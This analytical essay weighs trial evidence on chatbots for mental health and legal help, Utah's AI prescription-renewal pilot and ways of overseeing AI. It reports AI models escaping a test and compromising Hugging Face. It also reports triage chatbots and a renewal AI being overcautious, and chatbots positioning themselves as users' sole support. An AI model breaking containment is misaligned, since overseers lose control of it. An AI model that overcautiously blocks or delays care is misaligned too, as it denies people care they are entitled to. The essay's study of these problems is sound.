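Kuta and colleagues came closer to testing what people do at home. For three weeks, they assigned 147 adults to use a therapy app called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT or neither. Both chatbots relied on automatic safeguards. On one depression questionnaire, ChatMind users improved by 0.47 standard deviations more than people who used neither, and ChatGPT users improved by 0.44 more. Neither chatbot had a clear effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

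The therapy app did not clearly outperform ChatGPT on any measure. But Kuta and colleagues designed the trial to detect only very large differences, so ChatMind could be considerably better or worse without the trial showing it. They also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and only 39% of the therapy group finished all their sessions.

Other trials have found little or no effect. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers gave 400 pregnant people and new parents, all from ethnic minorities, either a maternal health chatbot or a children's book each month. After a year, the two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, depression, emergency visits or sleep. The results make it implausible that the chatbot lowered anxiety by much more than 0.8 points out of 21, or depression by much more than one point out of 27.

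That chatbot gave health information rather than therapy, and participants did not have to be distressed to enrol. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports that about one woman in eight has depressive symptoms around the time of birth, so many participants probably had little to gain. Heavier users had higher anxiety scores, but the trial can't establish whether anxious parents used the chatbot more or using it more made them anxious.

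The most realistic comparison is with waiting for a therapist. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, researchers offered the chatbot Wysa to people waiting for talking therapy from the National Health Service in London. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points among people with Wysa and 2.59 among those without. Of 625 people invited, 76 entered the trial and 30 of those dropped out of contact, so the study was too small to settle whether Wysa helps. The low uptake also matters, because a chatbot can't help people who don't want to use it.

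*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled trials and found that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations but had no significant effect on anxiety. Kai's results were nearly the opposite, so one chatbot's results may not apply to another.

For comparison, HealthDay's *Therapist-Led Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Aids Depression* (2026) reported a trial of 334 adults in which human therapists who delivered CBT by instant messaging improved depression by 0.43 standard deviations. The effect is similar in size, but the trial compared the therapy with usual medical care and measured the result after six months, while chatbot trials often use a waiting list and end within weeks. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a review that found no substantial benefit from chatbots at three months,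 though Kai's effect on anxiety lasted that long.

### Lawsuits and crisis figures

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. Google had licensed the technology behind Character.AI and hired the company's founders. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, into a harmful emotional and sexual relationship before he died by suicide in 2024. Other families alleged that chatbots had contributed to a teenager's death or encouraged self-harm.

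The companies settled without disclosing the terms. The cases never went to trial, so no court decided whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths or crises. A settlement is poor evidence of whether a claim is true, because companies sometimes settle weak claims to avoid costs and publicity, as well as strong claims they expect to lose.

Even if every allegation were true, the lawsuits would not show how often chatbots cause such harm. Some families never sue or never learn what their child was writing. Lawsuits also leave out the cases in which a chatbot persuades a teenager to call for help. The chatbots in these lawsuits played invented characters to whom young people became attached, and they may carry different risks from a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms.

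OpenAI's figures cover far more people. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. Another 0.07%, or about 560,000, were estimated to show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so its estimates could change.

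These are counts of people in distress, and they don't measure how much of that distress, if any, ChatGPT caused. About 5% of American adults report having seriously considered suicide within the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. The percentage would be far higher among people who call a helpline, and that isn't evidence that helplines cause suicide.

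OpenAI also reported that its newest model at the time behaved as the company wanted in 91% of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the remaining 9% can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people received a bad reply each week. The score also measures whether replies follow OpenAI's guidelines, which may not match whether they help or harm the person.

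Measuring the harm from unsupervised AI requires a comparison group. In the trial of therapists who worked by instant messaging, 12 serious adverse events occurred in the therapy group and two under usual care, although the researchers judged none definitely or probably due to the therapy. Therapists may have heard about events that nobody would otherwise have recorded. If a newspaper had found 12 such events among a chatbot's users, it might well have blamed the chatbot.

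A trial large enough to measure a chatbot's effect on suicide deaths is hardly feasible. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Suppose researchers gave 100,000 people a chatbot for a year, compared them with 100,000 who had none, and the chatbot raised the suicide rate by half. They would expect 21 deaths in the chatbot group and 14 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The existing trials, with a few hundred participants each, could not detect such an effect. Researchers could instead measure more common events, such as suicide attempts and emergency visits.

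### How current chatbots respond to a crisis

Tests with invented users can't measure how often chatbots cause harm, but they show what chatbots write. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) wrote 112 psychiatric cases with a language model's help, and a psychiatrist checked them. Each chatbot received a message with all the relevant facts and chose how soon the person needed care.

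| Care the person needed | Right urgency | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 46.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Within 24–48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Immediate | 94.4% | – | 5.5% |

The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. They often identified that the person was deteriorating but understated the danger because a classic sign, such as active suicidal intent, was missing. They reported high confidence in all 23 answers, so their stated confidence would not have alerted anyone to the mistakes.

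Nearly all the other mistakes were overly cautious. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases, which suggests that they differed mainly in how readily they called a case urgent. An unnecessary appointment is a minor drawback for someone who would otherwise wait too long, but people may stop believing a chatbot that keeps sending them to a doctor. The clinicians who rated the same cases gave the same answer as a colleague only about 63% of the time.

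Weilnhammer and colleagues contrast these results with a test of ChatGPT Health, which under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies among 60 mainly general medical cases written by clinicians. That product may have done worse because of its design, the cases or the information it received. It is therefore risky to assume that one chatbot will be as accurate as another.

The psychiatric test was also easier than real life in that its messages, which had a median length of 564 words, left out nothing relevant. Participants in the Oxford trial often omitted crucial symptoms.

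A crisis rarely ends with one message, and the person may refuse help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The user in the script disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined suggestions of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

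Every conversation included a referral to outside help, nearly always in the first reply. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending it when the person refused. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In all five available comparisons between two versions of the same chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner.

Giving up on a referral sooner isn't necessarily worse. The Claude models seldom repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated it, but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the subject changed. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established which approach helps more.

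Two other behaviors are harder to defend. Chatbots that stopped referring people sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, although suicide prevention training teaches people to connect someone with help. And of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user from doing so. Someone who can't afford a therapist or fears that a helpline will send the police needs help with that problem more than they need the phone number again.

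Simulated users may not react as patients would. A real person might accept help at the third suggestion, close the app at the second, or feel abandoned when the chatbot drops the subject. Both teams also connected to the models directly rather than through the apps people use, which may add safeguards.

Neither test compared the chatbots with a friend, a search engine or a helpline. A worried friend might miss more than 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies, and a search page that displays a crisis number offers no follow-up questions. Nepal and colleagues cite research that found only a minority of people call a crisis number they see while searching online about suicide.

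### Civil legal help

The lack of an alternative is even more obvious in law. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans received no help, or not enough, with 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them. About three-quarters of low-income households had faced at least one civil legal problem in the previous year, such as an eviction, a debt, a custody dispute or the loss of benefits.

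Self-help materials are a poor substitute for a lawyer. Ellen Degnan and colleagues randomly offered some low-income people in Philadelphia a volunteer lawyer for their divorce and referred others to self-help resources. Those offered a lawyer were far more likely to be divorced 18 months later. AI has plenty of room to improve on self-help materials, but the study doesn't show that it would.

The field evidence mostly comes from professionals. Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim gave legal aid workers paid AI tools, and most reported becoming more productive. The workers could correct the output, so the study supports supervised use. Supervised use may still help people without lawyers indirectly, if it lets legal aid offices take more cases.

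Eike Schneiders and colleagues showed members of the public legal advice from lawyers and from a language model. When people didn't know who had written it, they were more willing to act on the model's advice. Their willingness isn't evidence of whether the advice would have won a case.

No randomised trial appears to have tested whether a general chatbot helps people without lawyers get better results in real cases. Such a trial would be easier than one on mental health because courts record the outcomes. Researchers could offer a chatbot to some tenants facing eviction lawsuits, give others the court's usual leaflet, and compare how many in each group respond in time and how many keep their homes.

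Even within a single case, unsupervised AI may be better than the alternative in some ways and worse in others. Some tenants lose eviction cases because they never reply to the court, and a chatbot that explains the summons and urges them to respond could help them even if it gets some of the law wrong. But a tenant could lose his home if the same chatbot gave him the wrong deadline, when the right one was printed on the summons.

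### If a tested product disappears

Restrictions could also change the alternatives. If states ban therapy chatbots, as several have, some people may see a therapist, but others may turn to a general chatbot or download a free model that runs on their own computer and has no crisis alerts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specialised product seriously harms 2 of every 1,000 users, a general chatbot 5 and a therapist 1. A ban sends a share p of the product's users to therapists and the rest to the general chatbot. Counting only harms, it helps when

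p + 5(1 − p) < 2

so more than 75% of users would have to find a therapist. If the general chatbot were no more harmful than the specialised product, the ban would reduce harm as soon as anyone reached a therapist. The case therefore depends on where people go and on whether the specialised product is really safer.

One example is Woebot, a therapy app that its maker closed on 30 June 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Woebot chose from answers that the company's staff had written, and researchers had tested it in trials. Its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had not yet worked out how to regulate large language models. ChatGPT, which its maker did not market as a treatment, remained available.

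The closure shows that regulation can remove a cautious product and leave a less tested one in place. No published study seems to have followed Woebot's users, so it's unclear whether they moved to ChatGPT when the app closed. Some had probably moved earlier because they preferred a chatbot that could talk about anything.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) interviewed 18 American adults who used language models for emotional support at least once a week, asked how this compared with other kinds of help, and had eight people keep diaries for four weeks. It recruited only people who already used such models, so it can't show how many would otherwise have chosen a specialised app, a therapist or nothing.

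Better evidence that people get around restrictions comes from programmers. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading blocks increased. Programmers are unusually able to get around a block, and a depressed teenager or an elderly patient may find it harder.

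Downloadable models are harder to study because no company sees the conversations. Researchers could learn more from the state bans by surveying people in Illinois and in similar states without a ban, before and after such laws take effect, about what they use when distressed. Until someone does this, displacement is a plausible objection to restriction, but there is almost no direct evidence of how large it is.

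### Who is likely to gain

The evidence is most favourable for adults with mild or moderate depression or anxiety who have no therapist, are not suicidal or psychotic, and use a chatbot designed for therapy with people ready to step in. Such people do better with some chatbots than on a waiting list, at least for a few weeks or months. This supervision can be inexpensive. In a pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and did not need to contact any of these participants.

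The evidence for using ordinary ChatGPT without supervision comes largely from one small trial. The trial gives some support for letting mildly depressed adults use ChatGPT while they wait for help, but none for letting them use it instead of that help.

The evidence doesn't favour leaving a person in crisis alone with a chatbot. Kai's researchers excluded suicidal students and Therabot's staff intervened when users expressed suicidal thoughts, so their good results don't apply to unsupervised use by suicidal people. Chatbots now recognise most emergencies when someone describes them fully. At three in the morning, a person may turn to a chatbot first, which is a reason for it to respond well and help them reach someone else. Teenagers need separate trials, because nearly all the participants in these trials were adults and the worst allegations concern minors.

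In law, unsupervised AI is better suited to tasks where a person can check the output against a document, such as understanding a summons. A tenant who relies on a chatbot to decide whether to give up his lease may do worse than if he had waited for legal aid, or better than if he had signed without asking anyone. No trial has measured either comparison.

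## What oversight would make public use acceptable

Therabot did well in its trial while a researcher read every message. A service with millions of users can't review every message, so somebody has to decide when reviewers may check less and what evidence they need first. The fullest test of this gradual reduction so far is in Utah, where the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions since January 2026. Doctors approve every renewal at first and will check fewer later if the results are good.

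### How the AI renews a prescription

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule for a limited time so that a company can test an AI product. The agency that regulates the industry must consent, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title.

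The AI may renew about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not start a treatment, change one or renew controlled substances. A renewal has five steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. Doctronic checks the prescription against records from Surescripts, a network that shares prescription data. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
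3. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and lab tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.
5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.

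Suppose the woman with weak kidneys takes metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, which the kidneys remove from the body. The AI would ask about her recent tests. But she might not know that her kidneys had become weaker, and the pharmacy records would show only that she had been collecting the same tablets.

Human review decreases over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after it is made. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

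Reports differ on what the figure of 250 counts. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gave it as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, as did a state spokesperson in a MedPage Today article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* refers to 250 cases. The signed agreement specifies 250 patients in total. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello reads it the same way, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state can amend the terms in writing, so the spokesperson may have been describing a later change.

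The drug list has at least nine classes, so counting by class would mean at least 2,250 prescriptions. Counting by patient would give an average of about 28 patients per class and little more than one per drug.

### The first five months

Utah published early results in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, for instance because the patient needed new lab tests. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals according to some accounts, and 97% according to others. Both figures come from the state's data.

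TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing doctor agreed with the AI in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a blog post that called the results "very reasonable", used the 97% figure.

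The second opinion could only raise the score, because second doctors seem to have reviewed only the renewals that the first doctors questioned. Out of 1,000 recommended renewals, the first doctors accepted 910 and questioned 90, and the second doctors cleared about 60 of the 90. If second doctors had also reviewed the 910 and questioned 9% of them, another 82 would have been in doubt.

When the AI passed a case to a doctor, the doctor agreed 69% of the time and otherwise thought the AI had been too cautious. Combining the two kinds of case gives the share of all the AI's decisions that the first doctor agreed with:

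0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 = 0.85

More than half of the disagreements were about excessive caution, which usually costs a patient time rather than exposing her to the wrong drug.

The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, which had an interest in a high rate of agreement because it saves money if the results allow it to reduce their work. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the review, though it doesn't mean that the doctors approved bad renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation for the state's medical board, reports that an independent evaluation has begun. Its results don't seem to be public yet.

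Doctronic had given the state a still higher figure before the launch, saying that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 cases. Those cases were urgent-care consultations rather than renewals, and Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reported critics' complaint that the finding had not been peer reviewed.

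Doctronic was still in phase one in August, after seven months. Either it had served fewer than 250 patients, the state had extended full review, or the state was counting by drug class. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about the pilot only after it had started, and in a letter of 20 April asked the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose and check for side effects or new interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also objected to treating renewals as low-risk paperwork.

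The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This answers the objection for phase one but not for phase three, when most renewals would reach a pharmacy without a doctor having seen them.

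The state made a better argument two weeks later in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which compared the AI with how people actually get refills. A Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's approval. In many clinics, a covering doctor approves refills from a queue and may hardly look at recent tests. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's full health record would exclude many of the people who most need the service.

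As a compromise, the office recommended requiring Doctronic to encourage patients, on their first or second visit, to share their health records or accept a free video appointment with a clinician. Patients could decline, and Doctronic would record their reasons.

The memo argues for making this optional partly because the drug list leaves out medicines that need routine lab tests, so full records would add little. Yet it also mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, which is on the list. It proposes requiring recent lab results for several other listed drugs, including the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, and removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Clinical experts reviewed the list before the launch, but their review left in place problems that outside doctors later raised. The proposed changes followed public comments by members of the state's medical and pharmacy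 boards.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also reports that security testers found potential vulnerabilities in Doctronic's system when someone deliberately attacks it. The office judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that fixed blocks stop the system from issuing controlled substances. The finding is mainly about misuse and provides little evidence about whether an honest patient will get the right renewal.

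### What a clean record proves

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. That is reassuring, but the period is too short to rule out a fairly high error rate.

If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 250 cases, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. A clean record of 250 cases therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 1.2%. A useful shortcut is

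highest plausible error rate ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 cases contain no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate is about 0.3%, or 300 in 100,000 renewals. If the 250 patients were spread evenly across the classes of drug, each class would have about 28 cases, and even with no serious errors among them, the upper limit for that class would be about 10%.

These limits also assume that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only half, the limits double, so the true rate could be as high as about 2.4% even if reviewers found no serious errors in 250 cases.

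Utah's agreement gives no reason for choosing 250. The state could base the number on how much harm patients would suffer without the service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients would otherwise run out of medicine and that 2% of those would come to serious harm, or 200 people in 100,000. To show that the AI seriously harms fewer people than that, reviewers would need about 3/0.002, or 1,500, cases without serious harm. Utah's first two phases cover 1,250 patients, which is slightly too few on these numbers. The state should want many more cases for a drug that patients can miss for a month without harm.

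Waiting also carries a risk. The state's memo cites an estimate that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. The pilot has not yet shown how many of these deaths easier renewals could prevent. But full review can continue while the state finds out, because patients already get the convenience of the AI in phase one.

Random checks in phase three would detect rare errors slowly. Suppose Doctronic issued 2,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 was seriously wrong. A 10% sample would include one of these errors every five months on average. If the reviewing doctor recognised half of them, she would find one every ten months. By then, about 20 patients would have received a seriously wrong renewal. With a 5% sample, it would take 20 months to find one. Doctors would do better to check more of the renewals for blood thinners and fewer of those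 for vitamin D, which is also on Utah's list.

Changing the system can make earlier evidence out of date. After findings that the system was too cautious, Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The company also hopes to add new drugs. Both changes may be sensible, but the clean cases from the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. Mello has warned that vendors may be able to change an accepted system significantly without facing the same scrutiny again.

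### Why agreement is not accuracy

Utah's early results mostly measure concordance, the share of cases in which the reviewer agrees with the AI. It depends on the AI's error rate, e, but also on the reviewer's catch rate, c, and false rejection rate, f:

concordance = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − c)

Suppose 10% of an AI's renewals are wrong. A doctor who catches every error and never rejects a correct renewal will agree with the AI 90% of the time. A careless colleague who catches only three errors in ten will agree with it 97% of the time. If the company needs 95% agreement before it can reduce review, it would meet that threshold only with the careless doctor.

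The doctor and the AI can also agree and both be wrong. In Utah, the doctors used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the woman with weak kidneys didn't mention them, nothing in the request would look unusual, and the agreement between the doctor and the AI would count as a success.

Disagreement doesn't prove that the AI made a mistake, since second doctors sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the renewals that first doctors questioned. According to the state's presentation, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That level of agreement is a reasonable standard for judgement calls, but it can't reveal errors that the AI and the reviewers share.

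Doctronic has also rated the risk of each disagreement, and no reported case was worse than "minor-to-moderate". These ratings are more informative than a percentage, but they cover only the cases a reviewer questioned. In a June letter to the medical board, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that concordance alone does not show that the tool is safe to use independently. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses clinically significant problems.

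To measure accuracy, researchers would need information that neither the AI nor the first doctor had. They could order a kidney test for a random sample of patients whose metformin the AI had renewed, or follow hospital admissions for several months.

### The pilots of October 2026

Utah has since added three pilots, which cover refills, first prescriptions for acne, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment.

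Nolla Health runs the acne pilot (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Acne is milder than most of the conditions on Doctronic's list. But Doctronic's AI renews a treatment that a doctor has already chosen, whereas Nolla's AI proposes one for a patient who may never have taken the drug.

Nolla's pilot also has three stages of physician review. Physicians review every prescription in the first stage and at least 10% in the last. The share they review can fall only if agreement between the AI and physicians reaches 95% and the AI has not missed a "hard stop", a fact that should halt the prescription, such as pregnancy for some acne drugs.

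A numerical condition improves on Doctronic's agreement, which lists concordance as a benchmark but gives no figure that the AI has to reach. Doctronic's early results would fail a 95% threshold if the state counted only the first doctor's opinion (91%), but pass if it counted either doctor's (97%). The state therefore has to decide how to count before the results come in.

The rule about hard stops is the more useful of the two because it concerns a specific, dangerous mistake. Its value depends on how many of the reviewed patients have a hard stop. If only 20 did and the AI caught all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Nolla could add test patients with known hard stops until there were enough to judge the miss rate.

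The state will have to make such decisions often. Its presentation asked the medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

### How many reviewers it would take

Utah's pilots are tiny compared with general chatbots. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If N is the number of answers reviewed each week and t the minutes per review, a company needs

N × t / (60 × 40)

reviewers who each work 40 hours a week. Suppose that each user has one answer a week that needs review and that a review takes two minutes. OpenAI would then need a million full-time reviewers, about six times the membership of the American College of Physicians. The assumptions are generous to the company. Reviewers would take no breaks or holidays, and two minutes is very little time to check a patient's medicines. At ten minutes each, it would need five million.

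Reviewing 1% of those answers would take 10,000 people. A large company could perhaps hire that many, but the protection would depend on which answers the reviewers read. If they chose answers at random and caught 80% of the errors they saw, they would stop 0.8% of all errors. They would stop far more of the dangerous errors if software could reliably send them the highest-stakes questions.

Measuring how often a chatbot is wrong takes far fewer people than stopping each wrong answer. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 answers is seriously wrong, reviewers need to check about 3,000 answers and find no serious errors, however many answers the chatbot gives. If they spend half an hour properly looking things up for each answer, this takes 1,500 hours. Working 2,000 hours a year each, 75 reviewers could do this annually for 100 groups of questions, such as drug doses for people with kidney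 disease or deadlines for tenants facing eviction.

Reviewers would probably find some errors, and they would then need larger samples. They would also have to read private conversations, so the company would need users' consent or a good way to remove identifying details. A sample of answers can't show what people did after reading them. Even so, the company could tell the woman with weak kidneys how often its chatbot is wrong for patients like her.

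### Conditions that someone can test

"Human oversight" is too vague a condition for public use, because a company can meet it with a reviewer who catches no errors. The Utah pilots and the evidence on professional review suggest more specific conditions.

A reviewer should be better than the AI at the cases she receives and have enough time for them. A company can test both by planting known errors among her normal cases, as airports do to test baggage screeners, and removing any she misses before they reach a patient. If she catches 80 out of 100, her true catch rate is probably between about 71% and 87%. Planting correct answers too would show how often she wrongly rejects them. The company should repeat the test as she gets used to the AI, since automation bias may grow, and reduce her caseload if her catch rate falls.

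A doctor reviewing the AI's work needs more information than its summary. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic's AI cannot. A doctor who only reads the AI's notes can't measure it either. For some drugs, use of the AI should depend on a recent test result rather than a second opinion.

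Reviewers most need to be independent when their findings determine how much review continues. A company can employ the doctors who approve each renewal if outsiders choose and re-examine a sample of cases. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published a proposal for a federal office, funded by developers' fees, that would certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard. Such an office could also spare small states from judging dozens of products each.

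Someone must also be able to stop the system. Utah's AI office can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason. But the office might take weeks to learn of a problem, so a reviewing doctor who sees the same dangerous error twice should be able to halt renewals of that drug the same day.

Before release, the company should test the service with people like those who will use it, as Bean and colleagues recommended after the Oxford trial. For a renewal service, the test would include patients who forget a medicine or don't know their diagnosis. The company should measure what these patients end up taking as well as what the AI recommends.

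When an AI escalates a case, there needs to be someone to receive it and a time limit for handling it. Doctronic's AI passed 28% of cases to a doctor in the first five months, which shows that escalation was being used. But that figure doesn't include the cases that the AI should have passed on and didn't, which are the dangerous ones.

Incident reports can reveal some mistakes. Doctronic has to tell the state about complaints and any harm it learns of from a renewal. It may not learn of much, since it does not alert the doctor who first prescribed the drug, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The renewal appears in the Surescripts records, but the doctor would have to look there. An automatic message would cost little and reach the person most likely to notice a mistake. The American College of Physicians also wants reports of near misses, which are errors that somebody caught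 in time.

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents may miss harms the companies don't know about. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses OpenAI's disclosure to European regulators after its models broke out of a test and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI could report that incident because it had found out about it. If a patient takes the wrong dose at home on an AI's advice, the company may not find out unless it looks for such cases.

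Finally, patients should know who is liable. Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor. Yet in its public terms of service, the company claimed it could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, most patients could have claimed no more than $200 for a serious injury. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. The state's presentation lists changes to clarify liability as one of the pilot's improvements.

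The agreement had always preserved patients' right to sue, but an injured patient who read the terms might have concluded that she had no case.

### General chatbots and narrow services

A company that only renews prescriptions knows what its AI is for, which records matter and which mistakes are dangerous, so it can reasonably meet all of these conditions. The maker of a general chatbot can meet some of them for every serious subject and others only for selected questions.

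| Condition | General chatbot | Narrow high-stakes service |
|---|---|---|
| Professional review before release | Only for questions that software flags | Every output at first, fewer as evidence accumulates |
| Records beyond what the user says | Only if the user supplies them | Required where the decision depends on them |
| Measured catch and false rejection rates | For reviewers of flagged answers and samples | For every reviewer |
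| Independent checks of a sample | Yes, by subject and group of users | Yes, with more checks on riskier cases |
| Tests with real users before release | For common serious questions | For the whole service |
| Escalation | To a crisis line, pharmacist or legal aid office | To a named professional, within a set time |
| Incident and near-miss reports | Yes | Yes |
| Liability | For failing to test, monitor or correct known errors | For the decision itself |

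Holding Doctronic liable for its renewal decisions makes sense because the company invites patients to rely on them. Under the same rule, the maker of a general chatbot might block useful answers, and New York's bill carries the same risk. A duty to test and correct the chatbot would give the maker a reason to look for errors without making it liable for every wrong answer.

Under these conditions, a general chatbot should not give an individual dose as if a professional had checked it. If its maker's tests show that such doses are too often wrong for people with kidney disease, the chatbot should send those people to a pharmacist. A narrow service could instead have a doctor approve the dose, as in Google's guardrailed AMIE.

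Utah's phased approach is sound in principle because it adjusts the amount of review to the evidence. Its measurements have been weak so far, so the independent evaluators should report before the state relaxes its review.

### When the AI acts for the user

After-the-fact review is even less suitable when an AI agent acts for someone, for example by paying a bill, cancelling an insurance policy or sending a letter to a landlord. A chatbot's user has to act on the answer before it can do damage, and she may reconsider first, but an agent removes that pause. Somebody therefore has to judge the agent's plan before it takes any irreversible step, such as filing a court document, giving up a lease or sending money to a stranger. Steps that are easy to reverse, such as drafting a letter or putting a flight in a shopping basket, don't need approval, and if the agent asked about each one, the user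 would soon click "yes" without reading.

An agent's request for approval should state the consequence. A tenant who reads "Submit form?" learns much less than one who reads "This ends your lease on 31 March, and your landlord can hold you to it." But a clear request helps only if he can judge whether to approve it. If he doesn't know whether giving notice will cost him his deposit, his approval is a formality, and the agent should hold the letter until he has spoken to a legal adviser. Riskier prescriptions should also wait for expert review. In Utah's second phase, a doctor reviews the renewal only after the pharmacy has received it. If the pharmacy waited for her review before handing over these drugs, there would still be time to correct a mistake.
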